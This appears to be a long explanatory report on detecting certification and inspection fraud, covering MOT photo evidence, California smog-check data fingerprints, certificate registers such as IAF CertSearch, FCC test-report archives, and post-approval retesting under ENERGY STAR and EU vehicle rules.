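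The DVSA recorded fraudulent MOTs on 976 vehicles in 2023 and on 1,809 in 2024, according to GarageWire's *Illegal ‘Ghost MOT’ cases double across the UK in a single year*. These figures include only detected fraud, and the DVSA was getting better at detecting it. One tester can also change the total substantially. Motoring Research's *The number of ‘ghost MOTs’ has doubled in 12 months* mentions a single tester who issued 233 ghost MOTs, which would account for more than a quarter of the increase if all were issued in 2024.

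The enforcement figures have the same problem. Successful prosecutions rose from 20 in 2021–22 to 32 in 2024–25. In 2025–26 the agency acted on 829 cases of serious fraud, dishonesty or negligence, up from 783 the year before, and sent 35 to court (DVSA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026)). Garages carried out more than 42.5 million MOTs that year, so the 1,809 known frauds come to about one test in 23,000, but nobody knows how many went undetected.

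### A photograph in the test bay

The DVSA first planned to capture only the number plate, but then decided that a picture of the whole vehicle in the test bay would better prevent ghost tests (DVSA's *How we're combating fraud and error within the MOT*). The tester enters the vehicle's details, scans a code with a phone or tablet and takes the picture, which goes straight into the test record.

In the first trial, which ran for six weeks in 2025, about 170 testers at 62 garages uploaded more than 13,000 photographs. One showed a car in a gravel car park. DVSA's *Photos of Vehicles at MOT* reports that at the ten busiest garages a full test still took 40 minutes on average, while the average retest rose from seven minutes to nine. A second trial covered 244 garages, according to GarageWire's *DVSA expands photographic MOT evidence trial to 244 garages*. Across both trials, garages uploaded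 over 60,000 images with a 92% success rate, and 88% of those involved were satisfied with how easy it was.

The national rollout began on 3 August 2026, when another 2,500 garages got access. DVSA's *National rollout of Photos at Test* (2026) says the remaining garages will follow. Taking the photograph is still voluntary, though it may become mandatory.

The trials showed that garages can take the photographs, but not that photographs reduce fraud. The DVSA has not published counts of ghost tests at these garages before and after the trials, or a comparison with other garages. Garages that sell ghost MOTs are also unlikely to volunteer for a trial. The DVSA could learn more from the rollout by making photographs compulsory at some garages before others, in random order. It could then compare how often number-plate cameras recorded a car somewhere else at the time of its supposed test, at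 garages with and without the requirement. It does not appear to have announced such a plan.

The agency overstated its case in February 2026 when it said that photographs would make ghost MOTs "impossible". If 8% of photographs fail to upload nationally, about 3.4 million tests a year will have no picture, and a ghost MOT could go unnoticed among them. A tester can also photograph a similar car with the right number plates on it. The photograph doesn't have to show the garage's name, so an accomplice might take it in a different garage. A former MOT inspector told Autocar that testers could alter pictures taken on their own phones, and wanted testers to use a device supplied by the DVSA (Autocar's *Crackdown on MOT fraud comes under fire*).

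All these tricks take more work than typing in a registration number. Shaw would have needed 223 fake photographs, and each would have been evidence against him. Some people who now sell ghost MOTs would probably give up.

Others might bring the car in and pass it even though it should fail, and a photograph can't prevent that. Autocar reports that DVSA examiners retested 1,487 randomly selected cars and concluded that more than 10% of the cars that passed in 2023, about 2.9 million, should have failed. Many of these wrong passes were probably honest mistakes, but together they outnumber the known frauds by more than 1,000 to one. When a tester objected that photographs can't stop someone passing a car that should fail, DVSA replied that they were "only one part of a wider package of assurance measures".

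### Data from the wrong car

American cars from 1996 onwards have a computer that monitors the emission controls and stores a code when it finds a fault. In many states, inspectors test these cars by plugging in a scanner. When California was considering this method in 2010, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Widespread fraud’ in California’s smog test program* predicted that it would make fraud difficult, because the scanner would record the car's model and identification number and send the data directly to the state.

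Inspectors then started plugging the scanner into a different car that they knew would pass, which California calls clean plugging. Some use a simulator, which generates passing readings without any car.

A substituted car can be detected because its computer transmits more than fault codes. The data also include details such as which communication protocol the car uses and which readings it can supply, and these are generally the same for cars of the same model. If the inspector has entered a pickup truck but the data match a small saloon, the car tested is probably not the one entered. The state's Bureau of Automotive Repair builds what it calls a "vehicle fingerprint" from data on similar vehicles and compares every inspection with it in real time.

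*Certificate Blocking*, from the Bureau of Automotive Repair, describes how the bureau has used this check to block certificates since February 2017. The bureau first looks for stations with a pattern of irregular data. If one of those stations then submits an inspection that doesn't match the fingerprint, the system blocks the certificate and the owner has to take the car to an official referee. The result also appears in the car's public test history, where a buyer can see it. By about 2018 the bureau had blocked vehicles at roughly 500 stations.

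Inspection data alone can now support a case against a station. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) reports 1,534 such cases filed with the state's attorney general from 2016 to 2025. They led to 1,356 revoked licences, 139 suspensions and 258 probations. The penalties outnumber the cases, presumably because one case can involve several licences. These are administrative cases against licence holders, not criminal prosecutions.

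Filings peaked at 555 in 2017 and have not exceeded 115 a year since 2019. The bureau's 2026 report warns against concluding from this fall that the programme deterred fraud. There are fewer stations than before, cases take a lot of work to prepare, and the bureau has limited resources to pursue them. The bureau does say that blocking has been effective in deterring fraud, but it gives no figures.

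### Whether fraud fell in California

The bureau's roadside tests are better evidence because the garages have no part in them. The highway patrol directs randomly selected cars to an inspection area, where state staff test them. The failure rate in these tests fell from 19% in 2018 to 14% in 2025, while the rate at garages stayed about the same. A fall in wrongful passes would produce that pattern.

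Several other things might also explain the change. Drivers can decline the roadside test, and the mix of cars the bureau tests has changed. It tested about 7,000 cars in 2023 and 19,000 in 2024, most of them newer models. The bureau adjusts for the cars' age, but it can't adjust for everything that makes a driver agree to the test. It also now counts some newer cars with unfinished self-checks as passes, which lowered the roadside failure rate by about a percentage point. And the fingerprint check covers the whole state, so there are no stations without it to use as a comparison.

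Roadside test results suggest that the bureau is punishing the right stations. Cars last certified by a station whose licence had been suspended or revoked failed more often than cars from stations in good standing. The gap was 14 percentage points in the 2026 report but only 2 points in the 2024 report. The bureau says the two figures may not be comparable, since the punished stations differ from year to year. Neither figure shows whether the punishments deterred anyone else.

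Fraud has not disappeared. In one comparison, the failure rate for cars was 10 percentage points higher at the roadside than at garages. The bureau attributed about half of the gap to fraud, and the rest to statistical adjustments and to repairs made before the official inspection.

In Maryland, Ohio, Oregon and Washington, D.C., drivers can test their own cars without an inspector by plugging them into a self-service kiosk while a camera films the test. This removes the garage's incentive to please its customer, but the driver still wants a pass and now controls what gets plugged in. The California report notes concerns that drivers could use another car or a simulator despite the camera. It gives no figures on how often they do, and still suggests kiosks in parts of California for drivers' convenience.

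### Recordings that nobody checks

Texas stored data on every inspection, but staff had to analyse it by hand. State officials told NBC 5's *Fake Inspections, Real License Plates* that there were "no automated triggers, red flags, or thresholds". The kind of readings that led to a blocked certificate in California could therefore go unread in Texas.

Video is harder to search than numerical data. Surveillance cameras did not prevent bribery at Mexico City's emissions centres. The head camera recording from Celotex's first fire test did not stop the misleading second test, and proved useful only years later, at the Grenfell Inquiry.

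Nobody has to look at everything, though. Suppose that DVSA staff spent five seconds on each photograph. Looking at all 42.5 million a year would take about 59,000 hours, the work of roughly 36 people, and the agency told Autocar that it has 102 full-time-equivalent examiners who do only MOT work. A random 1% would take about 590 hours. If a tester submitted 223 fakes that a reviewer could recognise, the chance of catching at least one would be

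1 − 0.99²²³ ≈ 89%.

The weak point is that this check depends on what a reviewer can recognise. A reviewer can spot a gravel car park in five seconds, but probably not a well-made fake or a similar car with borrowed number plates. Comparing the photographs by computer would help find reused ones, much as the FCC found copied test data.

Even an authentic, carefully reviewed recording can show a test of the wrong thing. It can't expose a defeat device, and if the manufacturer submitted a golden sample, it shows a real test of a product that nobody can buy. To catch either, the reviewer needs something from outside the recording, such as a unit bought in a shop.

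Recording also burdens honest testers and their customers. British testers complain that they have to buy equipment and do more work while the maximum MOT fee has not risen since 2010. Some don't want to use their own phones, although the DVSA says it gets no access to anything else on them. Others object that customers never agreed to have their cars photographed. A manufacturer has more to lose than a car owner if a laboratory films its product before launch.

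Deleting recordings sooner reduces the privacy risk but can destroy evidence. The DVSA deletes MOT photographs after 13 months, which is long enough to keep them until the car's next yearly test. In Bristol, a court sentenced Shaw 28 months after investigators caught him. Under the present rule, the DVSA would have deleted any photographs from that autumn more than a year before the sentence, unless investigators had saved copies.

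## Public registers of certificates and reports

Unlike a recording, which usually only the tester and its regulator can see, a public register gives some information to everyone, including a buyer who has a certificate but no particular reason to trust the seller.

Registers can expose different problems depending on what they list. A list of authorised testers exposes testers that falsely claim authorisation, and a list of valid certificates exposes forged or expired ones. An archive of full test reports can also expose copied data, because readers can compare the reports. But finding a certificate in a register only confirms that the certifier issued it, and the entry looks the same if the certifier skipped the audit.

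### Lists of authorised testers

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, describes a three-step check for a management-system certificate in its *Technical Bulletin* (2021). The buyer first confirms that the accreditation body has signed the international arrangement for the relevant standard, then checks the body's website to see that it has accredited the certifier for that standard. The third step is to check the certificate itself, which in 2021 often meant asking the certifier.

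The EU's public list of notified bodies, NANDO, gives each body's number and the laws and products for which a member state has designated it. Mask buyers needed this information in 2020. But the list doesn't show which certificates a body has issued, so buyers can't use it to detect a forged certificate that carries a real notified body's name and number.

### IAF CertSearch

IAF CertSearch is a worldwide database of management-system certificates from accredited certifiers. It held about 400,000 certificates when it launched (IAF, 2020). The IAF's chairman, Xiao Jianhua, said organisations would no longer be able to claim an accredited certification they did not have. But certifiers did not have to upload anything, and in August 2021 UKAS warned buyers that the database was incomplete.

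MD 28 (IAF, 2023) then made uploading compulsory from 26 October 2024. For each certificate, the certifier enters the client's name and sites, the standard, the activities covered, the dates of issue and expiry, and whether the certificate is active, suspended or withdrawn. The certifier must update the data at least once a month and correct errors within two weeks. It does not have to enter the audit report, the auditors' names or the number of days they spent on site, so a certifier that never visits its clients could meet all of MD 28's requirements.

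Accreditors enforce the duty to upload certifications. Nineteen days before the deadline, UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2024) warned certifiers that missing it would put their accreditation at risk. Certifiers added more than 1.4 million certifications during the 12-month transition, bringing the total to over 2.55 million, according to *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025). Almost four years of voluntary uploading had produced only about 1.15 million. By September 2025, the total was above 3.2 million, from more than 2,400 certifiers, according to *IAF CertSearch API* (Johnston, 2025). Johnston runs Quality Trade, the Australian company that operates the database.

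That total is higher than the 2.4 million valid certificates in ISO's survey, but the database may still be incomplete. The total includes certificates that are no longer valid, and certifiers must keep the record of a suspension or withdrawal in the database for at least three years. The survey also covers only 16 standards. Nobody appears to have published the share of valid accredited certificates missing from the database.

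That share greatly affects how likely a failed search is to indicate a forgery. Suppose a buyer checks 1,000 certificates, of which 10 are forged, and the database lacks 10% of the genuine ones. The buyer would find no entry for the 10 forgeries or for 99 of the 990 genuine certificates, so only about one failed search in 11 would involve a forgery. If the database lacked just 1% of genuine certificates, about one failed search in two would.

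An English search can also miss a genuine certificate, because certifiers may enter a client's name in the local language and the English name is optional. Two companies can have the same name, and one could pass off the other's certificate as its own. MD 28 requires a company registration number only "as necessary", for instance where names may conflict. As ISO points out, the database lists only accredited certificates, so certificates from a careful but unaccredited certifier won't appear.

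### Germany's objection

Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce MD 28. In November 2024, DAkkS told German certifiers in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that they could stay out of the database without consequences for their accreditation. It also warned that uploading might break the accreditation rules.

DAkkS's main concern is confidentiality. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from disclosing information about a particular client to a third party without the client's written consent. It also requires them to confirm a certificate's status "upon request". DAkkS takes this to mean that a certifier must first establish that the person asking has a legitimate interest, though it accepts that knowing the certificate's number can be enough if the client has agreed. Uploading sends the data to IAF Database LLC in the United States, and then to Quality Trade, before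 anyone has asked for it.

DAkkS also worries about security, because a register entry can reveal where a power station or defence company has its sites and what each one does. Its long list of sensitive certifications includes information security, medical devices, food safety and ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

The IAF had taken the opposite view six weeks earlier in a letter to the Czech accreditation body, CAI, arguing that uploading is a separate duty from answering requests (IAF, 2024). EU law requires national accreditors to belong to the European association, whose rules require them to follow the IAF's mandatory documents. CAI agreed with the IAF in its *Information for representatives of certification bodies for management systems*. Two accreditors under the same EU regulation therefore give their certifiers contradictory instructions.

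IAF CertSearch's *Data Protection & Management* sets out the operators' general response to data concerns: the server is in Frankfurt, certifiers still own what they upload, the database holds no personal contact details, and certifiers can hide sensitive entries. An outside security review commissioned by UKAS found the protections reasonable.

This answers only part of the objection, because the server's location does not settle whether an American company may receive the data without the client's consent. A certifier that hides an entry has still uploaded the data, and MD 28 allows hiding only for national security, a significant safety risk or a government requirement. But DAkkS's position also means that a foreign buyer who can't find a German company's certificate in CertSearch learns almost nothing from its absence.

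### The cloned website

Fraudsters later put up a fake CertSearch website that was almost indistinguishable from the original, according to DAkkS's *Warning*. A forger can print the fake site's address on a certificate, and a buyer who enters the certificate's number there will find a matching record. DAkkS blamed the IAF for not registering similar web addresses in advance. CertSearch's operators do not appear to have replied publicly. Buyers can reduce the risk by starting from ISO's website instead of an address printed on the certificate.

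DAkkS used the incident to promote its own alternative, a digital accreditation symbol that protects an electronic certificate from unauthorised changes. Software can check the file without looking it up in a central database. But a symbol added on the day of issue can't by itself show that the certifier later withdrew the certificate, so the buyer still needs current information. A certifier could also add the symbol to a certificate after skipping the audit. DAkkS also had a wider dispute with the international accreditation bodies. Germany had declined to join the IAF's planned successor, and DAkkS attended its April meeting only as an observer (DAkkS 2026).

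### The FCC's archive of test reports

The FCC publishes a list of approvals and also makes applicants' data and laboratory tests available to the public under its general disclosure rules (*Availability of information relating to grants*). Manufacturers can generally keep schematics confidential, but usually not test reports.

Anyone can search the archive by laboratory. The FCC's order against SLG-CPC, the Dongguan laboratory with the 33 suspect reports, cites one such search, which returned 349 results. Every FCC identifier starts with a code for the company that holds the approval. In 13 of the order's 14 groups of products with matching reports, no two products share a code. Most clients would therefore have had only one report from a group and would have needed the archive to find others to compare it with.

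A program could compare reports from every laboratory by extracting the tables of readings, hashing each table and looking for repeated hashes. Sorting the hashes would avoid the roughly 8.4 million comparisons needed to check every pair of STS's 4,100 applications. A person would then have to check the matches, since a shared radio module or a table of calibration dates can produce innocent ones. To catch lightly altered copies, the program would also have to look for tables that agree in most of their values.

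The FCC does not appear to do this routinely, and its order doesn't explain how staff noticed SLG-CPC's first matches. In May 2026 the FCC asked the public how to modernise the database. IPVM, a publication that covers video surveillance, had suggested that investigators needed a better one. The FCC proposed making approvals searchable and machine-readable "to the extent possible". If the change covers only the approvals and not the readings in the test reports, it will help investigators find banned companies more than it helps them find copied data.

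Comparing reports is most useful before the FCC grants approval. The search could run whenever a certifier uploads a file and immediately alert the certifier if another product's report already contains the same readings.

Publishing reports also has drawbacks. According to Hackaday's *Using The FCC EAS For Fun And Profit*, FCC filings have revealed new products before their launch, including the Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer. The filings also give forgers a large supply of genuine reports to edit.

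### Medical devices in Europe

EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, links certificates to particular devices. Four of its modules became compulsory on 28 May 2026, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025) by BASG, the Austrian regulator. They cover companies, devices, notified bodies and their certificates, and market surveillance. Only authorities can use the market surveillance module. DNV's *EUDAMED mandatory use* explains that a manufacturer must register a new device before it first goes on sale, and that the notified body can link its certificate only after registration. This makes it harder to sell one device with another's certificate.

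EUDAMED is still incomplete. Devices already on the market had to be registered by 28 November 2026, and certificates issued before the start date must be entered by 28 May 2027, according to the Irish regulator HPRA's page *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*. Until then, a certificate may be missing only because nobody has entered it yet.

PIP's breast implants had genuine certificates, so listing those certificates in EUDAMED would probably not have exposed the implants. A system that combined what different authorities knew might have helped more. EUDAMED's market surveillance module lets authorities coordinate their oversight, according to MedTech Europe's *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone*, but none of the four compulsory modules is for reporting incidents such as ruptures.

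### Electronic certificates at the US border

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates products such as toys, has set up electronic filing of certificates for its own use. Importers of many products must hold a certificate stating that the product meets the safety rules. The agency used to collect these certificates only after it had picked a shipment for examination, so it couldn't use them to decide which shipments to pick (CPSC, 2025). Since 8 July 2026, importers have had to file the certificate data before the goods enter US commerce (CPSC, 2026). A CPSC notice extended the requirement to international mail from 22 October, and goods that pass through foreign-trade zones are covered from 8 January 2027.

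According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CPSC lists goods that may require electronic compliance certificates*, importers must state which safety rules the product meets, when and where it was made, when and where it was last tested, and who keeps the test records. The list omits the test readings, so the CPSC can't search for copied data as the FCC can. The CPSC could still look for a test that took place years before the product was made, or a laboratory that supposedly ran more tests than its staff could manage. An importer that names a real laboratory and a believable date will pass these checks unless someone asks the laboratory.

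Incomplete data trigger an electronic warning and may lead to closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Covington (2026). This helps catch careless importers, but a dishonest one can fill in every field.

The CPSC does not appear to have published any results from the first five months. In late October its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, cited 542 recalls and safety warnings covering about 26 million products, but according to EconoTimes' *CPSC Casts Counterfeit Safety Marks as a Trade Fraud Risk* (2026), these figures are for 2025, before filing became compulsory. Before the launch, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that officials expected filing to help with delays in port examinations, but that the CPSC had not developed an oversight plan.

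### Whether registers reduce fraud

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these registers reduces fraud. CertSearch publishes its numbers of certificates, certifiers and users, including more than 65,000 user accounts by January 2025. These figures don't show how many forgeries buyers found or how many forgers gave up. CertSearch could publish how many searches failed and, of those followed up with the certifier, how many involved a forgery.

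Germany's refusal to enforce MD 28 may make it possible to test whether the database deters forgers. If it does, forged certificates in the names of certifiers from countries that enforce MD 28 should have declined more since October 2024 than those in the names of German certifiers. Researchers could ask the supposed issuers to confirm a random sample of certificates from old and new tender files. They would have to watch for forgers who had switched to the names of German certifiers, because this would make the database look more effective than it was.

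The FCC's archive provides evidence that a register can help detect fraud, but not that it deters fraud. SLG-CPC and STS filed copied data even though test reports in the programme are normally public. Laboratories may have had little to fear because few people compare the reports. A few well-publicised searches for copied data might deter them.

CertSearch is harder for outsiders to examine. Its operators monitor users and block attempts to collect data in bulk, which protects certifiers' client lists but also stops researchers from looking for certifiers that issue more certificates than their auditors could plausibly have done audits for. Such certifiers could even gain business from the database, because a company that can no longer pass off a forged certificate may buy a real one, which CertSearch will show as valid, from an accredited certifier that skips the audit.

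## Testing products again after approval

A register can show that a certifier approved a fridge model, but someone has to test a unit to find out whether it meets the requirement. A retest can expose a false report even if the forger left no trace in the file, because it doesn't rely on the file. It can also expose a golden sample, a unit specially prepared for the certification test, if the retester gets an ordinary unit.

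### Choosing the sample and the test

The simplest way to get an ordinary unit is to buy one in a shop without telling the manufacturer. A regulator that asks the manufacturer for a sample may get another golden sample. Buying is harder for machines built to order and expensive for cars. However, the engineers who first measured emissions from Volkswagen's diesels on American roads used rented and borrowed cars.

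A retester can pick products at random, target those it suspects, or do some of each. Suppose that 2% of all models would fail but 20% of cheap light bulbs would. A hundred random tests would find about two failures, while a hundred tests of cheap bulbs would find about 20. But the regulator needs random tests to estimate how common failures are across the market, and random selection means that no manufacturer can be sure its product won't be tested.

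Repeating the original test is the most direct way to check the report, and manufacturers have little reason to object, because they designed the product to pass it. But a defeat device will detect the second test as easily as the first. A different test may catch the device, as road measurements did with Volkswagen, but a product that does badly in an unofficial test may not have broken any rule. The regulator then has to work out the cause before it can act.

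A programme can afford more tests if manufacturers pay for them, but a retester that depends on those manufacturers for other work has a reason to be lenient. If the government pays, the retester is independent of the manufacturers, but the budget limits the number of tests.

### How many retests it takes

Suppose that a share *f* of the products a tester has approved would fail a retest, and an inspector picks *k* of them at random. The chance that at least one fails is

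1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Share that would fail | 5 retests | 20 retests | 100 retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 12% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

The share of products that would fail a retest is usually smaller than the share with false reports. If a laboratory invents reports for 10% of its products, and a quarter of those products would fail, *f* is 2.5%, and twenty retests will probably find no failures. The other products with invented reports would pass, and a retest that records only pass or fail can't show that nobody tested them the first time.

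A retester can do better by comparing its readings with those in the original report, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The wireless earbuds whose report contained a mini PC's data might pass a retest, but their emissions would be unlikely to match that data at every frequency.

A single failure also does not prove that a report was false. The factory may have changed a component since the test, or the retester may have happened to buy a faulty unit. If 3% of honestly tested products fail a retest, a regulator that retests twenty products from an honest laboratory will find at least one failure 46% of the time, and five or more less than once in 3,000 times. The regulator therefore learns much more about a laboratory by adding up the results for all the products that laboratory tested.

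### The petrol-powered alarm clock

ENERGY STAR is a voluntary American label for products that use less energy than standard models. The EPA created it in 1992 and runs it with the US Department of Energy (DOE). In 2009 GAO, the congressional audit office, tested how hard the label was to get. It invented four manufacturers, gave them websites, mobile phones and rented mailboxes, and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that officials approved 15, rejected two, and had not answered the other three applications when the investigation ended.

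One of the approved products was an 18-inch-high clock radio that ran on petrol. An automated system handled the application, and EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the product description because the energy figures looked plausible. Another product, a room air cleaner, appeared on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. A dehumidifier was supposedly 20% more efficient than any rival on the list. Officials queried that figure but accepted an email that simply confirmed it.

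Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the testing body named in the application told them it had never tested the fan. They rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. They took the applicant's word that the air cleaner met a safety standard, and they never answered the fourth application. Four cases are too few to give a success rate, but officials rejected both products for which they insisted on the outside check.

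GAO tested only the programme's approval process. Officials told GAO that they also tested products on sale, but the EPA admitted that it tested only high-volume ones. Retesting could have exposed GAO's fictitious alarm clock, because testers would have had difficulty buying one.

### ENERGY STAR's yearly retests

DOE responded first by having independent laboratories test about 200 models of common appliances, such as fridges and washing machines (Electricity Forum's *EPA, DOE take steps to strengthen ENERGY STAR*). Since 2011, manufacturers have also needed an outside certifier's approval before using the label, and certifiers have had to retest some approved models every year (Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026)). A manufacturer's own laboratory could still do the first test if it joined a scheme in which outsiders witness or supervise the work (Consulting-Specifying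 Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*).

At the start of each year, the EPA tells each certifier which models it wants retested. These can make up as much as half of the certifier's quota in each product category, and the certifier picks the rest at random. According to ENERGY STAR, as of January 2026 certifiers had to retest at least 10% of models in most categories and 5% in others, mainly electronics. At the 10% rate, a model sold for four years has about a one in three chance of being retested.

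According to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products*, the certifier chooses which products to test from those it certified, and the tests normally take place at a third-party laboratory in North America. The brand owner pays for the tests and can dispute a failure before the product loses the label.

The number of units needed for a retest depends on how the product first qualified. If it qualified on a single test, the retest uses one unit. If it qualified on several samples, the certifier gets four units at once and the laboratory tests one. The laboratory tests the other three only if the first misses the requirement by 5% or more (ENERGY STAR (2024)). This protects a manufacturer from losing the label over one bad unit, but it also means a model that uses 3% too much energy will often keep the label.

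Some of the rules make the selection easier to predict or avoid. If a chosen model is unavailable, the certifier replaces it with another from the same brand where possible. Certifiers rely partly on brand owners to tell them what is on sale, so a brand owner could report a model as unavailable if it might fail. For commercial kitchen equipment, certifiers should retest no more than 10% of a brand's models in a category each year. Once a brand has reached that limit, it can expect no more retests in that category until January.

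The certifier also has a conflict of interest, because a failure casts doubt on its own approval and may lose it a client. The EPA's nominations limit the certifier's ability to avoid products it would rather not test. For washing machines, dryers and some other appliances, the retests can go through the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers (AHAM). AHAM doesn't certify products, so it has no approvals to defend, but its members make the appliances.

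#### What the failure rates show

In 2023 certifiers retested 1,218 models and the EPA disqualified 74, which it reports as a compliance rate of 94% (EPA, *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products*, 2024). The remaining 6% doesn't measure how often products in the shops fail, because the EPA picks some models it already suspects and some of the 74 had failed in an earlier year. For example, the EPA disqualified 18 types of LED lamp in 2023, but certifiers completed tests on only 21 lamps that year.

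Lamps and light fittings accounted for 43 of the 74 disqualifications. The EPA has since dropped nearly all of these products from the programme because lighting in general had become so efficient. Without them, 2023 would have had 31 disqualifications in 1,118 tests, or about 97% compliance. Later compliance rates may therefore look better even if no manufacturer has improved.

The overall compliance rate seems to have changed little since the reform. ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) reports that one industry programme, for heating and cooling equipment, reached 97.2% in 2012, four percentage points above the ENERGY STAR average. That puts the average at about 93%, compared with 94% eleven years later. The EPA changed the requirements and the product categories in between, so the small difference doesn't show that retesting failed to deter anyone. There is also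 no comparable figure from before 2011, when most manufacturers certified themselves.

The best hint of deterrence comes from compact fluorescent bulbs. Many brands buy their bulbs from the same few factories. From 2013, a brand whose bulb failed testing also had to retest other models from the same factory and document better quality control there. The disqualification rate then "decreased meaningfully", according to ENERGY STAR. But there was no comparison group, and LED bulbs were replacing fluorescent ones at the time, so some of the worst factories may have left the business.

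#### The programme in 2026

In 2025 the EPA planned to eliminate ENERGY STAR, but Congress gave it dedicated funding (Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it*, 2026). The law reserves at least $33 million of the EPA's 2026 budget for the programme. In March 2026 the EPA and DOE agreed to move its management to DOE, and on 28 August they published a plan to finish the transfer by July 2027 (EPA's *ENERGY STAR*, 2026).

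The label therefore survives, but the latest yearly retest results the EPA has published appear to be for 2023. The Congressional Research Service notes that the EPA has also not worked on updating its requirements since early 2025. If requirements stay the same while technology improves, they become easier to meet, which would also raise the compliance rate.

DOE already pays for and runs its own tests alongside the certifiers' tests, choosing only products it has some reason to doubt, such as those with a record of failures. *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) reports that supporters are encouraged by DOE's success with a similar partnership for buildings. DOE's recent enforcement record is less encouraging. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Does Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*, there was little public evidence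 for 14 months that DOE was enforcing its mandatory efficiency rules for appliances. It then sued the manufacturer Friedrich on the day it signed the agreement with the EPA.

### Cars on European roads

ENERGY STAR's retests largely repeat the test a product passed to get the label. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union added a new test for cars and began checking more of them after approval.

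The new test takes place in ordinary traffic with portable instruments, which removes the clues that Volkswagen's software used. A car has to pass both this test and one on rollers before it goes on sale, and authorities can repeat both later on cars already in use.

Regulation 2018/858 requires each EU member state to regularly test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The European Commission can also run its own checks, order recalls across the EU and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car, according to European Energy Innovation's *New rules on cleaner and safer cars now apply across Europe*. The regulation requires the Commission to test "at its own expense", according to the Joint Research Centre's *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report*. Neither the carmaker nor the national authority that approved the model therefore controls the Commission's tests.

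The known test programmes are small. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, measured 15 vehicles in a pilot study (Clairotte, Valverde Morales and colleagues (2018), *Contribution to the EU market surveillance*). It measured another 19 in 2018, in the laboratory and on the road (Joint Research Centre, *Contribution to the EU market surveillance*). Britain, then still in the EU, tested 28 that year, including trucks and buses (Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (2019)). Nineteen random tests would have an 86% chance of finding at least one bad model if one in ten were bad, but only a 17% chance if one in a hundred were.

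The Commission's tests in 2023 found few violations. The Joint Research Centre's *European market surveillance of motor vehicles* (2026) reports no failures in the standard tests on rollers and on the road. One vehicle failed the durability test, which concerns emissions as a car ages. No vehicle officially failed the test for fuel vapour, although pilot tests suggested that some might.

Some cars still emitted a lot in other conditions. Petrol cars produced high levels of carbon monoxide when the engine burned extra fuel, which manufacturers say protects some engines under heavy load. One diesel produced relatively high NOx at high altitude because its software switched off exhaust gas recirculation, which lowers NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine. Unlike Volkswagen's software, these were strategies that national authorities had in principle checked and approved. In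 such cases, a retest reveals a weakness in what the authorities allow, and the manufacturer may not have committed an offence.

#### Retests or better tests?

Before the scandal, diesel cars on European roads emitted several times the NOx limit on average. In 2023, none of the vehicles in the Commission's sample failed the road test. The change is large, although the results are not strictly comparable because the official road test covers only certain driving conditions.

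The Commission's checks can't explain most of the improvement. The Joint Research Centre reported in August 2018 that vehicles' emissions performance was improving (*Safeguarding compliance with new vehicle emissions legislation*, 2018), but the Commission only started testing under the regulation in September 2020. Carmakers may have prepared for the checks in advance, but the new road test is a better explanation, because a carmaker can't get approval for a model that fails it. Fear of another scandal probably helped too.

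Researchers could try to isolate the effect of retesting by comparing cars that came onto the market before and after September 2020 but faced the same limits and approval tests. If road emissions fell faster after that date, retesting might be part of the reason. The comparison would not be conclusive, because technology also improved during those years.

If EU authorities checking cars' carbon dioxide figures find that a manufacturer has artificially improved a tested vehicle's performance, they should correct the figures for that vehicle's whole family, because the rules treat the tested sample as representative. Lexaris, a service that monitors legislation, reproduces the provision.

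### FCC certifiers that check their own approvals

The usual benchmark for private certifiers that approve radio equipment for the FCC is to retest 5% of the products they approve. Certifiers have asked whether they must meet it within the same calendar year, since even in December they may not know how many approvals they will grant that year. The FCC has told its staff to address this when they revise the procedures, which date from April 2022.

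The certifiers also have trouble getting samples because some manufacturers don't cooperate. This suggests that certifiers often ask the manufacturer for the unit, and the manufacturer can then send another golden sample.

Even when the product is an ordinary speaker, the certifier has the same conflict of interest as ENERGY STAR's certifiers. The FCC wants the revised procedures to let certifiers report rivals whose checks they consider deficient. Rivals have a motive to report each other, but they may know little about each other's tests. The FCC could reduce the conflict by randomly assigning certifiers to retest products that other certifiers approved.

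At 5%, retesting would probably not have exposed SLG-CPC, the laboratory in Dongguan with the suspect reports. Its roughly 300 applications would have led to about 15 retests. Suppose that one in five of the 30 products on the FCC's list would fail, which makes six bad products out of 300. The chance of finding at least one is then

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%.

A certifier that found a bad product would probably have treated it as an isolated case. The FCC's engineer found the identical data without buying or measuring anything.

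### When retesting deters false approvals

Retests can give manufacturers a reason to choose a strict laboratory. If a manufacturer expects someone to buy its product and measure it, a false pass only delays the discovery of a problem until the product is in the shops, when fixing it costs more. This works only if the manufacturer thinks that a retest is likely and that failing it would be expensive.

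In Europe, the maximum fine could make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose that a carmaker saves €300 per car by breaking the rules and would pay the full fine of €30,000 per car if caught. A 1% chance of paying would cancel the expected gain, however many cars it sells. The fine is less of a deterrent if the carmaker expects it to be much smaller, or expects the authorities to approve its strategy.

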